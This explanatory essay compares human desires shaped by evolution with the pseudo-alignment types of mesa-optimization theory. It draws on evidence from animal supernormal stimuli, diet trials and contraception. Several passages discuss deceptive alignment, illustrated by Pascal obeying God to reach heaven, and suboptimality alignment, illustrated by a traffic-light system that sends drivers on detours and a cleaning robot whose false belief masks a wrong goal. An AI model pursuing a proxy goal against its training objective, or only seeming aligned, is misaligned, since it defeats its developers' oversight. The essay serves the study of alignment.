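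A desire for status is harder to classify if status and number of children are correlated only through a common cause, such as strength. Suppose that half of men are strong, and that strong men have five children and weak men three, whatever their status. If 80 per cent of strong men and 20 per cent of weak men have high status, high-status men average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 children, and low-status men average 3.4. But a weak man who gained high status by flattery would still have three children.

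Strength causes both status and children in this example, but if men can't make themselves stronger, it isn't an *X* that the desire for status can work through. Hunting skill can be, because a man may practise for years to win admiration, and the meat he brings home feeds his children whether or not anyone admires him. A correlation between status and number of children may therefore be evidence that wanting status served fitness if it comes from skills people can acquire, but not if it comes from fixed traits.

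Von Rueden and Jaeggi found a stronger association between status and surviving children where men could have several wives. We would expect this if status led to children by attracting wives, so side-effect alignment is probably the best single label. But women may also have chosen these men for the strength or skill that brought them status, and the data do not separate these explanations.

### Is any human desire purely instrumental?

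People want money largely for what it buys, which in ordinary speech makes the desire instrumental. Instrumental alignment is a narrower idea that requires a person to pursue fitness, or something very close to it, as a means to something else. A farmer who has children to work his fields and support him in old age fits this description, as does a king who needs an heir to secure his throne. But if children were no help, the farmer would seek security and the king would seek power in other ways, so such desires are only partly instrumental.

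The closest case may be the longing for a baby. If this is a desire for a small child's company, the surest way for most people in the past to satisfy it was to have a child. The child adds to the parent's fitness, but the parent wants it as a means to company. Adoption provides the company without adding to fitness, much as the potted plant provides dirt without a clean floor. However, ancestral people could also spend time with other people's babies, and someone who specifically wants a child of their own wants more than company.

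The glossary that accompanies *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* defines instrumental alignment more loosely. Under that definition, the system pursues the proxy, rather than the base objective, as a means to its own goal, so someone who eats fruit for its taste would qualify. The definition based on causal graphs is more useful for human desires because it distinguishes the fruit-eater from the farmer.

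People don't seem to value their pleasures as means to fitness either. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares imagines an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at what the enjoyment does for fitness, such as leading them to settle in safe places with plenty of food. Someone who valued the enjoyment only as a means to fitness should accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. He concedes that no small change to human psychology is likely to raise fitness dramatically, since selection would probably have found it already. This makes the offer unrealistic, but it doesn't explain why people would refuse it.

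### Children and kin

Caring about children and relatives looks more like caring about fitness itself, since people usually care most about their own children and more about siblings than about distant cousins. This resembles approximate alignment, as though people were calculating Hamilton's sum with slightly wrong weights.

A hypothetical choice shows how an approximation differs from a proxy. A woman can raise three children of her own, raise one and help her full sister have three extra children, or raise one and adopt three unrelated children. The table scores these options by inclusive fitness and by two other goals. The first goal is an approximation that gives the sister's children a weight of 0.4 instead of the correct 0.5. The second is a proxy that counts the children in the woman's home.

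| Option | Inclusive fitness | Weight of 0.4 for sister's children | Children at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise three of her own | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Raise one, help her sister have three more | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 | 1 |
| Raise one, adopt three | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With the slightly wrong weight, she still ranks the options correctly. She would choose wrongly between the first two only if her help let her sister have between four and five extra children, and then the loss would be small. Counting children at home leads her to adopt, which is the worst of these options for her fitness, though it would have led her to the best one if adoption were unavailable. A proxy may stay close to the base objective only while certain options are missing, whereas an approximation stays close across a wide range of conditions.

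Hubinger and colleagues draw the boundary a little differently. They define approximate alignment by the source of the error, which is the difficulty of representing the base objective inside the system. But they also use this difficulty to explain why brains would have proxies, so it doesn't separate the two types very well.

Imperfect agreement in the past doesn't distinguish them either. Doors and red objects matched perfectly in the maze, but no human desire ever matched fitness so closely. On AXRP, Hubinger pointed out that training often stops well before a system fits its data perfectly. Training can then produce a simple goal that fits fairly well instead of a more complicated one that fits better, so the proxy may be imperfect even in training.

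Most family feelings are proxies if we judge them by how they hold up in new conditions. Soares asks whether parents would protest that almost everything of value was lost if their children gave up their genomes and moved their minds onto computers. He expects that most parents would still love them. If he is right, parents care about their children as people, and this care has helped spread the parents' genes only because children carry them.

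The evidence on siblings supports the same conclusion, since living together predicts such feelings even between people who know they are unrelated. Siblings also continue to help one another when they are too old to have children, so they care about each other's welfare, not offspring. Help may vary roughly with relatedness, and one could call that weighting approximate, but people apply it to their relatives' welfare, which is a proxy for fitness.

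Some attitudes come closer to approximate alignment. A man who stopped caring for a child on learning that another man was the father would be responding to genetic relatedness, not just to years of living together. Wanting as many biological children as possible would come closer still.

### People who want descendants

Some people do deliberately try to leave descendants. A nobleman may care above all that his family line continues, and a sperm donor may try to have hundreds of children. *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness*, an essay that imagines a god trying to make people care about fitness, treats people's concern for their children and sometimes their "bloodline" as a partial success for evolution.

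Such people know what descendants are, and their goal depends on that knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues define corrigible alignment as the case where a system's beliefs include a model of the base objective and its goal is to do whatever that model describes. In internal alignment, the base objective is the system's own goal. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* illustrates these types with examples from Christianity (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method). Jesus is internally aligned because he wants what God wants. Martin Luther is corrigibly aligned because he wants to do what the Bible requires and studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal is deceptively aligned because he does what God wants in the expectation of going to heaven for it.

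The 2019 paper mostly treated corrigible alignment as a form of robust alignment. In a follow-up, *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, Hubinger argued that this requires the goal to refer to exactly the right thing, which is hard. If the goal refers to something that matches the base objective only under some conditions, the result is corrigible pseudo-alignment.

The nobleman is a good example if he counts only descendants who bear his name. His son's children then count and his daughter's do not, although on average he is equally related to both. The sperm donor's goal is closer to fitness, but it leaves out his effects on other relatives. The essay about the god describes a stranger mistake, in which someone who tried to care about their genes might reason that all living things have DNA and share a common ancestor, and end up wanting to increase the total number of living things.

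It can be hard to tell what such a goal refers to. Teaching the nobleman some genetics would be one test. If he then began to count his daughter's children as part of his line, he had always been aiming at his biological line and had been wrong about who belonged to it. If he didn't, he was probably aiming at passing on the family name.

A commenter on Hubinger's follow-up doubts that the distinction between having a goal and pointing to one is clear even for a computer program. The commenter imagines a program of ten billion bits in which flipping a particular hundred would produce a very different goal without making the program less capable, and asks whether it could have its original goal internally or must be pointing to it. The nobleman's reaction to genetics would be useful evidence about him, but it would not define the distinction.

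*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that people did not have the concept of inclusive fitness until quite recently. But selection can attach a desire to a concept that each person has to learn. For instance, babies don't know what gender is, yet many grow up to be attracted to a particular one. *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* uses this example to suggest that an inherited desire could also attach to a learned concept of fitness.

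However, Filan suggested, and Hubinger agreed, that such a desire could drift or disappear if people's proxies already led them to do much the same things.

A culture could also teach people to value having descendants. But *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness* warns that they might comply only to gain status or sex, much as Pascal obeyed God to reach heaven. The essay suggests moving them to a culture with the opposite values to see who still pursued descendants. Corrigible pseudo-alignment would describe those who did, but the term would then apply to a few people's considered aims rather than to a desire that most people inherit.

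### Does an adaptation-executer have a goal?

All these types are defined by comparing two objectives, so they apply only to a system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. An adaptation-executer might not do this. According to a comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, evolved mechanisms typically track "fitness affordances" such as food, mates, territories, offspring and kin. If each mechanism only responds to its own cue, there may be no goal to compare with fitness.

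Such a system could still have a behavioural objective, which is the goal its behaviour appears to serve. This is a very weak requirement, and Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. In the interview, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2 at a relatively professional level and behaved as if it were trying to win. He guessed that it had no coherent goal of its own and mostly followed rules of thumb that training had selected because they led to wins.

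One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay argued that the contrast between adaptation-executers and fitness-maximizers is confused, because the first term describes how organisms work and the second explains why they behave as they do. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, maximizes the expected value of its position by executing instructions.

The commenter is right that a system made of simple steps can have a goal, but it doesn't follow that the goal is fitness. Deep Blue calculates how good each position is and uses the results to choose a move. Another commenter replied that organisms don't calculate fitness this way, and think about things like eating and finding mates. Someone choosing between two fruit trees may well compare how much fruit they bear and how far away they are, rather than their effects on fitness. The chess comparison therefore supports the idea that people have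 mesa-objectives, and suggests that these are things like food.

Filan asked Hubinger whether he himself was a mesa-optimizer, given that he often acts on instinct, follows plans he made earlier, or just cooks because he is hungry. Hubinger answered that people clearly search and plan at least sometimes, although doing so before every movement would be far too much work. They might use planning to choose their habits. He considered humans a real but not a central example of mesa-optimizers, and warned that thinking too much about the comparison with evolution can easily lead people astray.

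Filan then asked whether he became an optimizer within an optimizer when he planned his moves in a game of Go. Hubinger thought not, because Filan would be using the same machinery to optimize for different things at different times. This describes human desires better than a single objective stored in the brain does. Hunger, sexual desire and ambition can each give the same planning ability a different goal, and each goal can relate to fitness in its own way.

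Aversion to sex with siblings rules out certain partners while people pursue other goals. People don't look for ways to avoid as much of it as possible. The aversion may well be an adaptation, but none of the types of pseudo-alignment fits it, because it isn't a goal that people plan by.

### Which label fits which desire

The best labels depend on what the person wants and on how that was connected to fitness in the ancestral environment:

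| What the person wants | Causal graph | Best label |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Sex → conception → fitness | Side-effect alignment |
| A sweet taste | Taste ← eating ripe fruit → energy → fitness | General proxy alignment |
| Status | Status → mates, allies and food → fitness; children → later status | Mainly side-effect alignment, partly instrumental |
| The company of a baby | Having a child, which is part of fitness → company | Close to instrumental alignment |
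| The welfare of one's child | Welfare → survival → fitness | Side-effect alignment |
| The welfare of siblings | Welfare → siblings' children → fitness | Side-effect alignment, with roughly the right weights |
| A lasting family line | Line continues → fitness, if the person is right about who belongs to it | Corrigible pseudo-alignment |

These labels describe how two objectives were related in the past, but they don't explain why the objectives later diverged. The robot that collects dust might start vacuuming soil because someone brought a potted plant into the room, or because it discovered soil in a plant that was always there. It was instrumentally aligned in either case. Similarly, calling sexual desire side-effect aligned means only that sex used to lead to children. It leaves open whether people now have fewer children because their environment changed or because they found a better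 way to get what they already wanted.

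## What happens when the environment offers stronger cues than selection prepared us for?

An environment can break the link between a desire and fitness if it contains something that triggers the desire more strongly than anything did in the past. In the maze example, this would be like adding a lamp that glows a brighter red than any door. Biologists use the term supernormal stimulus for an artificial or exaggerated cue that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural cue does. Popular writers apply the term to fast food, pornography and social media, but it comes from animal experiments, in which researchers could offer both the natural and exaggerated cues and count the responses.

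### Gull chicks and a striped rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip. When a newly hatched chick pecks at the patch, the parent brings up food. In the 1940s the biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard gull heads with patches of different colours. Later accounts often report that the chicks pecked most at red.

In Tinbergen's original data, herring gull chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched head more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures. The biologist Carel ten Cate studied some of the data sheets and cardboard heads that Tinbergen left in Leiden when he moved to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, reproduces ten Cate's conclusion that Tinbergen's successive accounts moved further and further from the data, including on when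 and how Tinbergen did the experiment.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran the experiment both ways. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, chicks lost interest in it and it was not the favourite. When they showed every head equally often, red came first and the order of the other heads stayed the same. Tinbergen had guessed correctly what would happen in an experiment that he described but never carried out.

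The red patch is the natural cue, so this episode concerns the normal response. The supernormal stimulus comes from work that Tinbergen published with Albert Perdeck in 1950. They found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip than at a realistic head, but they did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, did so in a closely related species. In one series she compared the rod with a plain model head and with heads that each had one of the rod's features:

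| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thinner bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a longer bill | 11.1 |
| Head with the rod's red colour | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes | 17.1 |
| Rod | 20.9 |

The rod drew twice as many pecks as the plain head. The gains from the four separate features add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's lead of 10.5, which suggests that chicks respond to a sum of features rather than to a picture of a parent. But in another series, the plain head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference not statistically significant. The other heads in that series each had three of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suggests that these attractive models may have raised the chicks' general level of pecking.

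Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod resembled a parent's bill as a crouching chick first sees it from below. When Ross-Smith tried a model of that view, chicks pecked at it about as often as at the side view. The white stripes, which had the largest effect, don't occur on these gulls' bills. Chicks may instead take the rod for food, since worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and striped. Michael Conover and Don Miller reported in 1981 that gull chicks called to realistic heads but were mostly silent as they pecked at rods. The rod may therefore not be simply an exaggerated parent, and even in this famous case it is unclear which natural cue it exaggerates.

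### Why a response can peak outside its usual range

Animals can acquire such preferences through learning. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes how this happens in pigeons that receive a reward for responding to a light of one colour and a punishment for responding to another. The reward makes them respond to similar colours too, and the punishment makes them avoid colours similar to the punished one. Suppose that the rewarded light has a wavelength of 550 nanometres and the punished one 560, and that the two effects combine as

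response(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − 550)²/200) − 0.6 × exp(−(*x* − 560)²/200)

where *x* is the wavelength of a new light. At 550 the response is 0.64, but at about 546.5 it reaches its maximum of 0.70. The pigeon responds most to a colour that has never brought it a reward, because that colour is almost as good as the rewarded one and further from the punished one. Psychologists call this peak shift.

Selection could shape an inborn response in a similar way. If male beetles left more offspring by approaching large brown females and ignoring smaller brown males, their interest might peak at a size larger than any female. The shift need not be big. In a 2023 experiment with bumblebees, *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* found only a weak peak shift. The bees visited a new stimulus about as often as the rewarded one.

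Effects are likely to be larger when the cue varies in intensity. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, report that when stimuli differ in intensity, as louder and quieter sounds do, the response often keeps increasing beyond the familiar range. When a new stimulus only rearranges the same amount of stimulation, as a change of colour does, the response is usually strongest to a stimulus close to a familiar one.

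Selection cannot correct responses to cues outside the range that ancestors encountered. A male beetle could inherit the rule "prefer the largest female" or the rule "prefer the female closest to 40 millimetres". If no female exceeds 40 millimetres, males with either rule make the same choices and leave the same number of offspring. The rules lead to different choices only when something larger appears, just as seeking doors and seeking red objects led to different behaviour only in a new maze.

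Ross-Smith reviews evidence that animals have preferences they could never have acted on in nature. Female least auklets, a species of seabird, prefer males with crests, although males of their species have none. Females of one frog species prefer mating calls that end with an extra sound their own males never make. Some of these preferences may be accidents of how the senses work, while others may have evolved for a different purpose. Several fish species prefer red mates, for instance, perhaps because red marks nutritious food.

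### Beetles on beer bottles

In Western Australia in 1981, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, golden brown and covered in small dimples. The bottles were also large and golden brown, with small bumps near the base. In an experiment described in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the two men placed four bottles on open ground, and two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males mount the bottles in all, and each stayed until the men removed it, including one whose genitals were being bitten by ants.

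Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the beer bottles' colour and the reflections from their bumps attracted the males. A wine bottle of a different brown did not attract them. They called the beer bottles supernormal releasers of mating behaviour. But they did not give males a choice between a bottle and a female, so they showed that males mistake bottles for females, but not that males prefer the bottles.

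Even a mistake this complete might do a male little harm. Gwynne told Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that sperm takes little to produce, so males can make an occasional error without losing much. Suppose that a male gains ten offspring by mating with a female and loses the equivalent of a tenth of an offspring in time on a wasted attempt. He does best to approach anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being female. An indiscriminate rule then works well, even where there are a few bottles. However, Rentz added that ants were dragging beetles off the bottles, and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles. If the risk of death raises the average loss from a wasted attempt to five offspring, the male should approach only when the chance is above one in three.

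Males' attraction to the bottles may not harm the species, because the males that avoid the bottles might still fertilize all the females. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the 1983 paper claimed only that bottles could interfere with the mating system. KUNC reports that brewers removed the bumps after learning that the bottles were affecting the beetle population. That story is doubtful because, as Scientific American pointed out, nobody had studied whether the bottles had that effect.

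### Mismatch and ecological traps

A supernormal stimulus need not do harm. A chick lost thirty seconds pecking at Ross-Smith's rod. Evolutionary mismatch, by contrast, means that a trait lowers fitness or health in a new environment because selection shaped it in a different one. A mismatch can also occur without an exaggerated cue. The kibbutz may be an example, since living together in childhood no longer indicated kinship there.

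Someone who claims a mismatch has to identify the trait, describe how the new environment differs from the old one, and measure a loss of fitness caused by that difference. Comparing past and present won't establish the cause, because many things change together. Far more children survive to adulthood now than among foragers, so a person with a harmful desire might still have more surviving children than an ancestor for whom the same desire was useful. It is better to compare individuals within the new environment who differ in the trait or in their exposure to the new cue.

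Ecologists call a habitat an ecological trap when animals prefer it, or choose it as readily as others, although they reproduce less well there. Mayflies, for example, find water to lay their eggs in by the horizontally polarized light it reflects. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported that dry asphalt reflects similar light, and that darker, smoother roads polarize it more strongly and attract more mayflies. Eggs laid on a road dry out and die, so following a cue that mayflies have relied on for a very long time directly reduces their fitness there.

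The loss of reproductive success can also be partial. In Montana, Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto (2007) measured the habitat preferences and nesting success of olive-sided flycatchers in naturally burned forest, where these birds often breed, and in forest that loggers had thinned to a similar openness. The birds preferred the logged forest, but their nests succeeded only about half as often there.

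A population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in Nevada evolved its egg-laying preference in a recent environment, a grazed meadow not much more than a century old. Cattle ranchers had brought in a European plantain, and the butterflies' caterpillars survived better on it than on their native food plant. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan (2018) followed the population for decades as selection led the butterflies to prefer laying eggs on plantain. After the ranch closed and the cattle were gone, grass grew up around the plantain and shaded it, the caterpillars became too cold, and the population died out.

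Some popular examples fall between the beetles and the flycatchers. KUNC mentions hummingbirds that died when they touched red electric-fence insulators they had mistaken for flowers, and sea turtles that hotel lights lead away from the sea. The hummingbirds that died certainly lost fitness, but working out how the attraction to red affects hummingbirds' fitness overall would require knowing how many die this way and how much the others gain by finding real flowers.

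### Ultra-processed food

The human taste for sweet and fatty food is the standard example of mismatch. Honey is about 80 per cent sugar and cola only about 11 per cent, less than ripe grapes, which contradicts the usual account of sweets and soft drinks as supernormal stimuli, sweeter than anything in the ancestral environment. Modern sugar is new in how easy it is to get. A Hadza man has to make a hard climb for honey, whereas cola is available within minutes at any hour. Modern foods also combine sugar with fat, salt and a soft texture in ways that few wild foods do.

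In a controlled experiment, Kevin Hall and colleagues tested whether such food makes people eat more (*Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*, 2019). Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made largely from extracted ingredients such as refined starches, oils and sugars, usually with additives. Twenty adults lived at a US research hospital for four weeks, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order. They could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the meals they served on the two diets for total calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

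People ate about 500 kilocalories more a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on it and lost the same amount on the other diet. Because everyone ate both diets, differences between people can't explain the result. This is strong evidence that a change in the food supply alone can change how much people eat, although two weeks is a short time and life in a hospital ward is unusual.

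The study of ultra-processed food is weaker evidence for a supernormal stimulus. A supernormal food should be more appealing than natural food, but participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant. They did, however, eat them faster, and the solid food in the ultra-processed diet had nearly twice as many calories per gram because much of the fibre was in drinks. People may have eaten more because they took in the calories before they felt full. That would still be a mismatch between modern food and a sense of fullness that evolved with bulkier food, but it would affect when people stop eating rather than what attracts them.

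A 2025 trial found that the details of the diet matter a lot. Samuel Dicken and colleagues delivered food to 55 adults in England, most of whom completed eight weeks on each of two diets. One was ultra-processed and the other minimally processed, but both followed the British government's guidelines for healthy eating. People lost about 2 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one. The difference is in the same direction as the one Hall found. But if industrial processing were itself the supernormal cue, we wouldn't expect people to lose weight on a diet full of it.

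Another 2025 trial, by Jessica Preston and colleagues, came closer to measuring fitness. Forty-three young men spent three weeks on each type of diet, some with enough calories for their needs and some with 500 extra a day. They had about a kilogram more fat after the ultra-processed diet, even when the calories were the same. That diet also lowered their levels of follicle-stimulating hormone, which helps to control sperm production. Their sperm tended to move less well too, although that difference could have been due to chance. The trial did not track whether the men later had trouble fathering children.

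These experiments are short, and obesity develops over years. Obesity might instead arise because people in rich countries move less than their ancestors did. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky et al., 2025) tested this with measurements from 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from foragers to office workers. People in richer economies were heavier and had more body fat, but they burned more energy in total because their bodies were larger. After adjustment for body size, they burned only about 6 to 11 per cent less. The researchers estimated that eating more contributes roughly ten times as much to the rise in obesity as burning less energy. Among populations with dietary data, those that ate more ultra-processed food also had more body fat.

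That study compares environments, as a claim of mismatch requires, and Hall's trial tests one difference between them. The cross-population study can't show by itself that ultra-processed food is to blame, because richer populations differ in many other ways and the researchers inferred how much people ate from how much energy they used. Together with the trials, though, it makes a good case that human appetite evolved with a different food supply and leads many people to eat too much of what is now available.

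### Health and fitness

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, heart disease and several cancers, but it is much less certain that it reduces fitness, because most of these illnesses come late in life. A woman who has three children by the age of 35 has the same number of children whether she dies at 70 or 80. If she dies earlier, she may give her grandchildren less help, but this probably reduces her fitness much less than having one fewer child would.

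Obesity can also reduce fertility directly, for example by disturbing ovulation. How many births this prevents depends on how many children people want. If obesity cuts a couple's monthly chance of conceiving from 20 per cent to 15, they will wait an average of 6.7 months instead of 5. A couple who want two children will usually still have two, but a couple who keep having children for as long as they can will have fewer over twenty years. The loss is greater for couples who cannot conceive at all, whether they want two children or as many as possible.

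Markus Jokela and colleagues reported in 2008 that Americans who were obese as young adults had fewer children by their late forties, partly because they were less likely to marry. Social prejudice may therefore explain some of the difference. But a 2010 analysis of women in Framingham, Massachusetts, by Sean Byars and colleagues found that heavier women had slightly more children. Pregnancies can add weight, so this doesn't show that being heavy raises fertility. The two studies don't support a confident claim that the modern diet has made people reproduce much less.

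Diet may be the best human example of mismatch in medicine but only a mediocre example of misalignment with selection, because the base objective in the analogy is inclusive fitness, not health.

### The dispute over sucralose

Sucralose is an artificial sweetener that is about 600 times as sweet as table sugar by weight and provides practically no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares use it in their 2025 book to show how a proxy can fail. Selection favoured eating energy-rich food, but people ended up with a preference for sweetness, and they now drink sweet liquids with no energy in them. In a causal graph, sucralose would be a separate cause of the sweet taste that ripe fruit also produces.

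*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a social scientist, objects to judging sucralose by whether it provides energy. Selection favoured eating energy-rich food only because doing so helped people reproduce. Where food is plentiful, extra calories can do harm, so the reviewer argues that sucralose brings people's eating closer to what helps them reproduce. The reviewer adds that people don't want unlimited amounts of sucralose, and nobody starves from eating it instead of food.

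The two sides are partly describing different links in one chain. The taste for sweetness tracked energy, and energy tracked reproduction. Sucralose breaks the first link, while abundance has weakened or reversed the second. When both fail at once, a person can reproduce more successfully than when only one does. But if foragers were short of food and half the sweet fruit in the forest contained sucralose instead of sugar, those who followed their taste would waste effort on it, and selection would favour those who could tell the difference.

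A climbing shrub in Africa bears berries that contain brazzein, a protein that tastes very sweet to humans but supplies few calories. Elaine Guevara and colleagues (2016) found that gorillas have mutations in a sweet-receptor gene that probably stop them from tasting it. They suggest that the plant gets animals to spread its seeds while giving them few calories in return, and that gorillas have evolved a defence. The mutations could have spread for another reason, but they are what one would expect if responding to a false signal of sugar reduced gorillas' fitness.

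The reviewer's claim that sucralose helps depends on evidence that it keeps people's weight down. In a trial by Janne de Ruyter and colleagues (2012), 641 Dutch children drank one small can of sweetened drink a day for up to eighteen months, without knowing whether it contained sugar or a mixture of sucralose and another sweetener. Children who got sugar gained 7.4 kilograms, and those who got sweeteners gained 6.4. Growing children normally gain some weight, but the extra kilogram came from the sugar. The result applies to people who would otherwise drink sugar, not to those who would drink water. In 2023, the World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners for weight control because it saw no clear long-term benefit and some signs of harm in observational studies. However, the people who switch to sweeteners in such studies may be those who are already gaining weight.

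Even if sucralose prevents some obesity, it may increase fitness only slightly. The review's claim that obesity is terrible for fertility is unsourced, and the evidence on numbers of children is too mixed to support so strong a claim. The safest conclusion is that sucralose satisfies a taste that used to lead people to energy-rich food, and that it has a small and uncertain effect on how many children they have.

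Sucralose doesn't satisfy the whole desire for sugar. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues (2008) studied mice with a genetic defect that prevented them from tasting sweetness. The mice still came to prefer sugar water over plain water, but not sucralose, so their bodies must have detected the calories after they drank. If people have a similar mechanism, the mesa-objective includes more than a sensation on the tongue, which may be one reason sucralose has not replaced food.

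### Pornography and online status

The evidence is much weaker for sex and status. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction*, a 2015 review, presents internet pornography as a supernormal stimulus. It supports this by analogy with birds that preferred to sit on large, colourful artificial eggs, and by citing the psychologist Deirdre Barrett, whose 2010 book extended the idea to sweets, pornography and video games. *The ARCH model*, a theoretical paper from 2025, repeats the claim for fast food, pornography and digital media. Both papers support the claim with analogy or citations, which are weaker evidence than Ross-Smith's peck counts.

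In 2005 Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt let thirsty male macaques choose between juice alone and juice with a photograph. The monkeys gave up some juice to see the hindquarters of females or the faces of high-ranking males, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. This suggests that sexual and status cues keep some of their value on a screen. But these were ordinary photographs, and the experiment did not offer the males a choice between a picture and a real female.

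Pornography is supernormal in Tinbergen's sense only if it triggers sexual desire more strongly than a willing partner does. Many people use it when no partner is available, which doesn't show that they prefer it to a partner. Heavy use by some people could reflect a strong response, but it could also reflect that pornography is free, private and always available. As with sugar, easy access may matter more than the strength of the cue.

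Showing a mismatch would also require evidence of lost fitness. Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer (2018) found that married Americans who began using pornography between two surveys were nearly twice as likely to have divorced by the next one, 11 per cent against 6. An unhappy marriage could lead to both the pornography use and the divorce, so the result doesn't show that pornography caused the divorces. Divorce is also a poor measure of fitness, since people may already have had all their children, or may have more with someone else. And if couples use contraception, having sex less often need not reduce births.

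There is better evidence that online status cues, such as likes, seem to work as rewards. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million social media posts by over 4,000 people and found that their timing fitted a model of reward learning. People posted sooner when their recent posts had attracted more likes, much as an animal presses a lever more often when it yields more food. A popular post can bring approval from more people than an ancestor would have met in a lifetime, and the response might keep rising beyond the range our ancestors experienced. Nobody appears to have shown that it does, or that a thousand likes from strangers please people more than the respect of a few friends.

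When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018, participants spent more time with friends and family and reported slightly greater well-being. This suggests that Facebook had been replacing some of their time with others in person, but the experiment did not measure fitness. Status used to bring mates, allies and food, and status earned online still can, since someone with a large following may gain money and partners from it. To show that the internet has weakened the link between the desire for status and these benefits, researchers would have to find that people who pursue approval online gain less of them than they would by pursuing it elsewhere.

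## Is contraception a broken proxy or an old desire pursued more capably?

Male jewel beetles approach large, brown, dimpled things, a habit that became harmful when people began leaving beer bottles in the bush, though the beetles had learned nothing new. Contraception fits that pattern less easily because people use it on purpose. A woman on the pill knows that sex can lead to a baby, and that is usually why she takes it. One could still call contraception proxy breakdown, on the grounds that the modern environment has broken the link between sex and children. Or one could call it suboptimality unmasking, on the grounds that people always wanted sex without so many pregnancies and have now found a good way to get it.

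### Behaving well because of a limitation

Unmasking can happen only to a suboptimality-aligned agent, one with a wrong goal and a limitation that makes it behave well. Hubinger and colleagues list false beliefs, bad reasoning and too little computing power as possible limitations. Such an agent differs from one that has the right goal but sometimes makes mistakes, because its mistakes produce the good behaviour and training selects it for making them.

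Their example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist, so it cleans diligently and scores well. If it learns that the dirt only moves somewhere else, it no longer has a reason to clean, even if the room stays the same.

Hubinger and colleagues describe another case that they suggest may be more realistic. An agent can reach its goal by a simple strategy or a complicated one, and only the simple one also serves the base objective. The agent knows only the simple strategy at first, so it behaves well until it has run long enough to work out the complicated one, and then it switches.

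Both cases have human counterparts. Before the 1920s, doctors often told couples who wanted to avoid pregnancy that sex was safest in the middle of the menstrual cycle, which is close to the most fertile time. Couples who followed this advice had children because of a false belief, much as the robot cleaned because of one. Contraception in general looks more like the case with two strategies. Unprotected sex is the simple strategy, and using contraception takes more knowledge or equipment.

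### Five conditions

An essay on LessWrong, *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, makes this comparison in detail. Its author describes it as something like a student's critical essay, and it spells out the 2019 definition as five conditions:

1. The agent's objectives differ from the base objective.
2. The strategy it uses to pursue them does well on the base objective during training.
3. It doesn't use strategies that would serve its own objectives better, because it doesn't know of them or can't carry them out.
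4. At least one of those better strategies would do worse on the base objective.
5. If the agent gains new information or new physical capabilities, it will adopt such a strategy.

The objectives in the first condition can be a mixture that even includes the base objective. This fits people, who want children as well as sex and comfort. In the essay, "physical capabilities" means the range of actions open to the agent. Its hypothetical example is a system that controls traffic lights and has learned to keep queues at red lights short, which normally speeds up traffic. When the city lets it control road signs too, it shortens the queues by sending drivers on long detours. The author admits a weakness in this example, since a real system would probably receive feedback about the longer journeys and correct itself.

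The essay concludes that the standard examples of human misalignment are all cases of suboptimality alignment. People in the ancestral environment pursued sexual pleasure in the ways available to them, which led to births. As people became more capable, they found pornography, sex toys and birth control. They also became able to produce as much fatty and sugary food as they liked.

Birth control meets the fourth condition only if people want something besides sex. A couple who wanted only sexual pleasure would get about as much of it without a condom, so using one would be no improvement by their own standards. It would be an improvement if they also wanted to avoid pregnancy, keep their evenings free or give more attention to the children they already have. The old desire that contraception serves is therefore a combination of wanting sex and not wanting another child just now. This combination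 need not be recent, since a forager with a baby could have wanted the same thing.

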